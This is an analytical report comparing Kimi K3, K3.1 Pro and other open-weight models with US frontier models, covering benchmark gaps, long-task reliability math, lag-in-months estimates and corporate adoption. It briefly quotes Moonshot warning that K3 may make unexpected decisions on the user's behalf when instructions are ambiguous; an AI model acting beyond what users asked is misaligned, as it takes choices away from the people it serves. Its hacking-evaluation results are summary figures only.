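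The price differences are large enough to outweigh a fair number of errors. Vals AI (2026) ranked V4.1 Flash 15th of 56 models on its index, with 57.9% accuracy. It was the cheapest of the top 15 at 30 cents per test, while Kimi K3 had practically the same accuracy and cost $6.47 per test. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, also thought the early outside evidence supported the model's value for money more than its intelligence.

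Whether a cheaper, slightly worse model is the better choice depends on what a failure costs. The cheaper model wins if

saving per task > extra failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose one model costs 30 cents per task and succeeds 97% of the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds 99% of the time. The cheaper model saves $2.70 per task but fails on two more tasks in every 100, so it is the better buy unless a failure costs more than $135 ($2.70 divided by 0.02). A badly drafted routine email would almost never cost that much, but a payment to the wrong supplier or an error in a medical record easily could, especially if nobody notices the mistake at the time.

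The calculation also needs success rates for the user's own tasks, and a saturated test provides them only if those tasks are as easy as its questions. A company that wanted to move its old programs to a new language could not estimate GLM-5.2's success rate from its 97.8% on SMT. On PortBench, which tests that job, GLM-5.2's programs passed about 42% of the checks and Opus 4.8's passed about 61%.

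## Kimi K3 and performance on long tasks

When a model works as an agent, one mistake among dozens of steps can ruin the result, so small differences in accuracy matter more as tasks get longer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on July 16, 2026, came close to the leaders on most published tests but fell far behind on some tasks that require many correct steps. Its main rivals were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month before that.

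### The case for parity in July 2026

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) compares the model with five rivals on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted 30 wins for K3 over Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, 19 over Sol and 12 over Fable 5.

| Type of test | Number | Wins over Opus 4.8 | Wins over GPT-5.6 Sol | Wins over Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Work as an agent | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
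| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Half of K3's wins over Fable were by a point or less, while only three of its losses were that close. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort and used its own product, Kimi Code, as the harness for most of the coding tests. The harness hardly mattered on at least one of them, DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a simple public harness. Moonshot wrote four of the 35 tests, and K3 lost to Fable on two of those.

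Moonshot AI wrote that its K3 model still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience". Axios, relying largely on votes on the Arena website, wrote that China appeared to be rapidly erasing America's lead. K3 was first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites. Its rating was 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, K3 should win about 57 of every 100 votes against Fable 5. This is a real lead, but voters can judge a web page by its appearance without checking whether its code would be easy to maintain.

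Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on the version of its index then in use, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol. The strongest evidence for parity was K3's result on AA-Briefcase, because the test is private and has long tasks, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1543 for K3, behind Fable's 1574 and ahead of Sol's 1501. K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, Fable 56% and Sol 42%. Neither memorised questions nor attractive layout can explain K3's result, since the test is private and presentation was K3's weakest area. But K3 took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable, at an average cost of $10.57.

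Among Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, scaling01 found no tests of long documents, safety-relevant knowledge or pure reasoning, no serious test of mathematics, and no measure of how many tokens a model needs to reach its answer. K3 was weakest in two of the missing subjects, mathematics and hacking.

### Mathematics and hacking

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39% of Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. According to scaling01, K3 was also behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's first results.

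The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. It covers ExploitBench and an exercise on a simulated company network. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leaders' ExploitBench average is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

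| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network: completed runs, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 |

On ExploitBench, K3 didn't take full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which reached step 11 of the network exercise on average.

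UK AISI and CAISI again turned off the American models' outer safety filters. How K3 was hosted also limited which tests they could run on it. The network had no defenders, so finishing the exercise doesn't mean a model could do the same to a well-protected company.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In its launch announcement, Moonshot AI described K3 designing a small computer chip in one 48-hour run. It also described K3 reproducing an astrophysics result in about two hours, a task that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. These examples show that K3 can finish such projects, but not how often it fails at them.

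The network exercise is more informative because the testers ran the same task repeatedly. The next table is based on the assumptions that each model's true chance of success equals its observed completion rate and that attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | Three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kimi K3) | 65% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 22% |
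| 70% | over 99.99% | 34% |

The middle column is relevant to someone who can run a task many times and easily recognise a good result, such as a mathematician with a program that checks proofs or an attacker who needs to get in only once. A company that wants an agent to close its accounts every month cares more about the last column, where even the leaders do poorly.

Ten runs is a small sample, but if K3 were as reliable as the model that finished seven, it would fall at least this far behind only about 1% of the time. For the same comparison with the model that finished six, the chance is about 3%.

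An average over many different tasks is a weaker measure of reliability. A model that scores 50% might succeed every time on half the tasks and never on the rest, or have an even chance on each. In practice, the results are a mixture of the two. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

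### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent and the model can't recover from any of them, its chance of finishing is

P(success) = pⁿ

| Steps in the task | 99% accuracy per step | 97% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 32 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.01% |

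These two models would score two points apart on a test of single steps, and many people would call them equal. But the first would finish 100-step tasks nearly eight times as often.

For the network exercise, the formula implies that finishing all 32 steps one time in ten requires about 93% accuracy per step, and finishing six or seven times in ten requires 98% to 99%. If a run ended at the first error, K3 would then complete about 12 steps on average and the leaders 25 to 27. The actual averages were higher, at 17 and 28.5. With so few runs, some of the difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the later steps were harder, or if some runs got stuck and used up their token budget instead of ending with one fatal mistake.

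The assumption that errors are permanent is also too pessimistic for many tasks. A programmer's agent can run the tests, see that something broke and try again. If a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

A model that gets 97% of steps right and repairs two-thirds of its errors has an effective accuracy of 99%. It would finish as many 100-step tasks as a model that makes a third as many errors but never notices them. Success on long tasks therefore depends partly on noticing mistakes, which tests of short questions barely measure.

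K3 has two known weaknesses that could cause errors over a long run. Moonshot AI warned that K3's output can become very unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. This could lower K3's scores in an outside tester's harness. Moonshot AI also said that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. This could make K3 perform worse in real use than on benchmarks, where most tasks have clear instructions.

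### Kimi K2 Thinking

An earlier Moonshot model had shown the same pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking, released on November 6, 2025, scored 67 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GPT-5. In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI advertised that the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, such as searches or commands.

The number of actions a model can take is different from the length of task it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced a measure of the second, the 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results, which in a simple form is

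P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

METR estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. K2 Thinking's is about 54 minutes. If each model made fatal errors at a steady rate, GPT-5 would finish 86% of half-hour tasks and K2 Thinking 68%. On eight-hour tasks, they would finish 9% and 0.2%. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the gap between the two models equals roughly nine months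 of progress.

METR's measurement may be somewhat unfair to open-weight models. METR's tasks are private, so it needs an outside company that will run the model correctly without keeping the data, and a faulty set-up would lower the model's score. But CAISI also found K2 Thinking well behind on work that takes many steps.

| Test (% correct) | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
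| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 86.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 91.9 | 77.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 40.0 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, which seems a little harsh given its 14-point gain on CVE-Bench.

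The index included tests of agents but still didn't show a larger gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) ranks the model second for work as an agent, but mostly because it scored 93% on one test, in which it played a customer-service agent for a phone company. The model came sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard, which involves more open-ended work on the command line. It also needed about twice as many tokens as GPT-5 to complete the index. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a review from the time, called it a good model but noted that fewer people were describing their experience with it than one would expect after a major release.

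METR had not published a time horizon for K3 by August 2026. Even if it had, comparing K3 with the newest leaders would be difficult because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### Larger coding jobs and office work

Followers trail by different amounts on different tests of realistic work. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is among the hardest for them. For the first version, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A model's code change has to work, be well tested, keep to the request and follow the project's style. It scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on.

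In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
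| Meta's Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Cognition's SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Muse Wonder was under 8 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older test and 21 points behind on the new one. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference, because neither model was near the maximum on either version. Cognition's own model lost the most, so the company evidently didn't design the new test to favor it. Cognition also says that open models have a lot of room to improve, especially Western ones. Longer tasks may not explain the whole change, because version 2.0 also has stricter grading and covers more projects, and developers had already had months to tune their models to the old version.

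Followers do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from ordinary occupations, of which Artificial Analysis runs its own version. In July, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1668 and Fable 5 at 1760, so Fable should win about 63 of 100 comparisons. Franzen reported that in October, on a revised version of the test, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at 1846, just behind Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Muse Wonder Full at 1857. The 20-point difference means Opus should win about 53 of 100 comparisons, which is close to parity.

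The difference between these two tests suggests that length alone isn't the problem. An office task with a clear brief and a finished document at the end may take hours, but a weak paragraph on page 3 doesn't usually spoil page 10. In a large change to a program, though, one wrong assumption can break all the code that depends on it.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro changed

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on October 23, three months after K3. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model's further post-training as large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. Because the base model stayed the same, comparing the two models isolates the effect of that training unusually well. Franzen reports these results from Artificial Analysis.

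| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% | 54 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 5 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% | 2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | 2 |

K3's 13% is striking because the model had nearly matched Sol on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 88.3% to Sol's 88.8%. But K3 is probably less weak than the 13% suggests. On Moonshot's private test of long coding jobs, K3 scored 56.0%, only about five points below K3.1 Pro's 61.2%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also has strict checks and limited computing resources, and K3 was slow, so it may have failed some tasks that it could have finished under looser limits.

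K3.1 Pro's gains extended to only some command-line work. In Moonshot's published comparison, it scored 51.7% on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 46.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.5%. But on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks, it scored 38.1%, while Opus scored 63.3% and Astra 68.1%. Moonshot took some of these figures from other testers, and conditions varied, but a gap of 25 to 30 points is too large for that to matter much.

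The July hacking comparison is hard to repeat. K3.1 Pro rose from 41% to 64% on Artificial Analysis' index of security tests, but Moonshot AI had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A low score on ExploitBench would now be weak evidence of how reliable the model is on long tasks in general.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the overall index in October, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 among the models listed in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). In the South Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 박 (2026) took this as a sign that Chinese companies were right behind the American ones. Days later, the 3-point gap widened to 12 in version 5 of the index, which includes FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave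 a gap of 11 to 12 points in December. That matches K3.1 Pro's gap with Opus 5.5, but Claude Fable 5.2 is about 19 points ahead of K3.1 Pro.

### Why followers do worse on some long tasks

Distillation could leave gaps wherever the stronger model refuses to answer. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. K3 could then match the leaders at general programming and still be poor at hacking. This plausibly explains the ExploitBench result but not the FrontierMath one, since the filters don't target mathematics. The weakness in hacking may not be permanent either. K3.1 Pro scored better on security after more reinforcement learning, though Moonshot hasn't published enough detail to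 rule out new distilled data.

A narrower range of training tasks would explain more of the results. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check, and someone has to build each one. If a follower has good practice tasks for websites, office documents and common coding problems, its model will learn to avoid and repair the mistakes that occur in them, but it may still make basic errors in a laboratory's data pipeline. scaling01 suspects that developers can improve quickly on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index because those tests are prominent and suit this kind of training. The best evidence is K3.1 Pro, which gained 54 points on one command-line test with the same base model but remained far behind on another.

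Computing power affects how quickly a follower can widen that range, because practice on long tasks takes a lot of it, especially for a weaker model. A model with 99% accuracy per step needs about three attempts at a 100-step task for each success it can learn from. With 97%, it needs about 21. Developers can reduce the computing required by rewarding partial progress or starting with shorter tasks, but a company with fewer chips will still get through fewer tasks. In late November, EconoTimes reported that limits on advanced chips could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

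Computing power also limits the base model. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. In July, scaling01 thought that K3 might have caught up with one generation of American models just as the leading companies were finishing a much larger one. Outsiders can't check this. But the small gains on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam suggest that more practice helps less with hard science than with command-line work, and that hard science may require a larger or better-trained base model.

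## Seventeen benchmarks and the size of the gap in months

Kimi K3 beat the leaders at designing web pages but did far worse than they did at hacking, so any single figure for the gap between them averages very different results. In 2026, analysts estimated that the best followers were anywhere from six weeks to ten months behind. They were mostly looking at the same few models, so much of the disagreement must come from how they measured the gap.

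*How far behind are open models?* is the most detailed attempt to measure the gap. It compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with about 110 data points in total. Ihle (2026), who runs WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, announced it at the end of May.

### Timing each threshold

The researchers set thresholds on every test, usually five points apart. For each threshold, they measure the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does. Each gap is one data point, which they date to the open model's release.

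Suppose closed models score 33% in January, 42% in May and 51% in September. The best open model stays at 28% until December, when a new one scores 46%.

| Threshold | First closed model to reach it | Gap in December |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | January | 11 months |
| 35% and 40% | May | 7 months (counted once) |
| 45% | September | 3 months |
| 50% | September | Still open, so not counted |

The method gives three data points with an average of seven months. But a closed model first did at least as well as the new open one in September, only three months earlier. The method therefore tends to produce longer gaps than a direct comparison with the newest open model. In the comments, a reader asked how one data point could put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind when it was evidently closer. One of the researchers replied that the model had closed a ten-month-old gap, which had to count even though the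 model itself was less far behind.

A benchmark adds nothing to the estimate of the gap in months until an open model matches a closed model's score on it. An earlier study of WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 models 11 months after the first of them was released. On several other benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 had matched o1-preview in about four months.

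### Public and private tests

In May 2026, the best open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The two sets share no tests, so this trend is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of questions. The results are nearly the same for Chinese open models alone back to July 2024, before which their gap was larger.

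The researchers suspect that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or tune their models to public tests. They also speculate that the gap in real work is even larger, because private tests resemble the tasks that developers train on and the big closed companies get more feedback from paying customers. Both ideas are plausible, but the private tests also cover different subjects. The public tests include school arithmetic, competition mathematics, academic questions and coding, while the private ones include abstract puzzles, research-level mathematics, long stories and METR's long tasks. All three tests that the researchers classed as "reasoning" are private. Weakness at unfamiliar puzzles could produce the same pattern, as it could with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

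Several errors probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. When the ARC Prize Foundation tests closed models on its semi-private puzzles, it sends the puzzles to the developers' own servers, whereas open models usually run on other companies' servers. If developers of closed models have benefited from this exposure, the gap measured on private tests is too large. Faulty hosting by other companies, already a worry in METR's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, could also have lowered open models' scores on other private tests.

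The gap on public tests, by contrast, probably looks too small, because developers usually report their best results. For Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had to add five Chinese models by hand from public or self-reported results, and every threshold that an open model was first to cross on that test depends on those results. Only six of the 17 benchmarks passed the study's own audit without reservations, meaning that a single independent tester ran every model in a comparable way. The gap may well be larger on private tests than on public ones, but probably by less than a factor of two.

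The study's estimate is also subject to a winner's curse, because the first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck, which lengthens the measured gap.

Finally, few tests cover every model, so the first model to cross a threshold in the data might not have been first if the missing models had been tested. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7, which also wrote nearly all the code, to judge whether each such model would still have been first. They overruled some of its decisions, each time to accept a data point it had rejected. Using a model from one of the leading companies to judge this question is awkward, but the researchers published its reasons, so anyone can check them.

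### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores into months

Epoch AI measures the gap on a single scale for all tests, using the item response formula described earlier. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other rating has a margin of error relative to those two.

The steepness of each test matters as well as its difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and the first ARC-AGI puzzle test have the same difficulty, 145.4, but steepness values of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model has to gain

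2 × ln(4) / a

points of capability, where a is the steepness. That is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. A follower that trails by ten percentage points on WeirdML is therefore further behind than one that trails by ten on ARC-AGI. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores, after an adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%.

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and found the last day when the best American model was no better. It treated ratings within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag came before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch's later ratings, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026.

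Epoch AI's estimates of the lag are shorter for open-weight models than for Chinese models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. Meta's Llama models probably account for some of the difference in the early years, since they counted as open but not as Chinese. The estimates also depend on when two models count as level. For the 2026 figure, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled scores, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher rating raises the lag from four months to six. Under the 5% rule, a model can also look closer to the frontier simply because its rating is less certain.

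The average gap in the same months was eight points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equal about seven months of progress. The same ratings can therefore support a headline of four, six or seven months. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is just above that range.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Changing the index can affect the estimated gap even more than changing the rule. In July, scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with earlier American models on the Artificial Analysis index and on a preliminary version of Epoch's index.

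| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Newest frontier model that K3 had passed | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.6 months older | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.3 months older |
| Next frontier model, still ahead of K3 | Claude Fable 5, 1.2 months older | GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months older |
| Estimate between the two | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between long-run trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
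| When the Chinese trend overtakes the American one | Late 2027 | Never |

Agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. The preliminary Epoch rating also drew on FrontierMath, chess puzzles and factual recall. Before those results came in, scaling01 had predicted an Epoch rating of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. The rating from actual tests was 155.5. The difference equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, though the margin of error on the tested rating runs from 153.9 to 158.2. K3's Artificial Analysis score was a leap, but *On Kimi K3* points out that the Epoch rating put the model exactly on the Chinese trend line.

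Estimates for GLM-5.2 had varied just as much a month earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) put it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI rated it level with a model six months older. Britain's AISI found that on hacking tests GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer exercises.

The forward-looking gap was longer than either figure for K3. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would rate 161 on Epoch's index. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months later. The forward and backward gaps would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but the American line was steeper on this index, so a follower would need longer to reach today's frontier than it had needed to reach the previous one.

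### Whether followers catch up faster each time

Cloutier and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about followers. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose a different set of tests for each, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of the era. The time roughly halved with each era.

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Average time between leaders' releases | Catch-up time in releases |
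|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. The last column divides the catch-up time by the average time between the leaders' releases, and this ratio has not improved. Followers match a given model sooner than they used to, but the leaders also replace it sooner. When Kimi K2.6 appeared in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, because each release may now be a smaller step, but it helps explain how catch-up times can halve while Epoch's estimate of the lag rises slightly.

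The halving also depends on a few choices, and with only three eras, one such choice can determine whether the pattern appears. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the firm's tests for the third era, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of the second era's 8.5 months. Those 8.5 months are counted from o1-preview in September 2024. Counting from the full o1 in December reduces them to a little over five, which leaves hardly any improvement between the second and third eras.

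There is some independent evidence that the gap has narrowed. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, however, Epoch put the best open model's lag in hacking at six to seven months.

### Models the public hasn't seen

All these estimates use release dates, and a company may finish a model long before it releases it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. The gap between the dates on which two companies finished comparable models is

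gap between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have finished Mythos up to 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a leader waits that long to release a model and a follower waits 30 days, a five-month gap between releases means a gap of nearly eight months between the dates the models were finished. Such delays don't easily explain why catch-up times have shortened, though, because OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days.

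A withheld model has no effect on the backward-looking gap until a follower comes close to it. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so scaling01 got the same five-month gap with or without Mythos Preview. The forward-looking gap grows immediately because the follower has further to go. Epoch lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

### Which abilities the number covers

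Lambert objects to treating the gap as a single distance. If a follower were level with the leaders on four kinds of work and 15 months behind on a fifth, its average gap would be three months, which would not match its gap on any of the five. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he has argued against averaging test results even for his own team's models.

The abilities used to measure the gap also change. Lambert estimates that testers shift to new subjects every 12 to 18 months. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for practice tasks in the next field, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Followers can therefore keep up on coding, which has plentiful public data and answers that a program can check. Lambert expects them to struggle more in law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are more private and testers don't yet have good benchmarks.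 If he is right, the measured gap could stay at five months while the gap in the newest kinds of work grew. But he also mentions many obscure tests on which open models do surprisingly well, so the leaders won't be ahead in every ability that the five-month figure leaves out.

### What followers say, and the latest estimates

Followers' own executives have often been more pessimistic than benchmark results suggest. In early 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, according to Fortune (2024), whereas Epoch's index never shows a lag above 14 months. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the company a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, TheWhiteBox reports. That estimate is compatible with a small lag, since a company can stay four months behind for years without taking the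 lead. The same article quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that China was "nanoseconds behind". DeepSeek estimated that its V4 Pro was three to six months behind, close to what outsiders found on public tests.

These admissions carry some weight because a company selling a model would rather appear level with its rivals. But they aren't measurements, and executives may have other reasons to be modest, such as wanting more chips or government support.

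Estimates from autumn 2026 still depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. It gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in hacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for a shorter general figure. The 93 days Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December are shorter still and also come from a broad index. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. Moonshot's next release will be an early test of that forecast.

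None of these figures shows what would happen if the leaders slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) treats this as the more important question. Chinese companies' progress comes partly from their own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American sources, including distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training tasks. If American companies stopped improving their models, followers would have nothing newer to distil, though they could keep learning from the existing models. A five-month lag therefore doesn't mean that followers would catch up if the leaders stood still for five months.

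## Companies that adopted followers' models

A company's decision to use a follower's model in its own work is another kind of evidence about parity. Three unusually well-documented American cases are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China began investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models in April 2026, and their Republican chairmen published a report on November 20 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report relies heavily on what the companies told the committees. The companies had reason to play down their dependence on Chinese technology, and the chairmen, who consider it dangerous, had reason to stress it.

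### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", as The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) reported. His remark was about speed and price, not whether Qwen was as capable as ChatGPT. Qwen is only one of 13 AI models Airbnb uses, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

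DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so the count is a poor measure of how much work the models do. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

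Some adopters say the follower's model is better. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) reports that DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost", and that the start-up Lindy had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models. In 2025 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya moved a company's work from Amazon's Bedrock to Kimi K2, calling it "way more performant". But Bedrock offers many models, and "performant" may just mean fast.

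### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the House report, the public learned that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after an independent developer discovered this. Moonshot then confirmed it and added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

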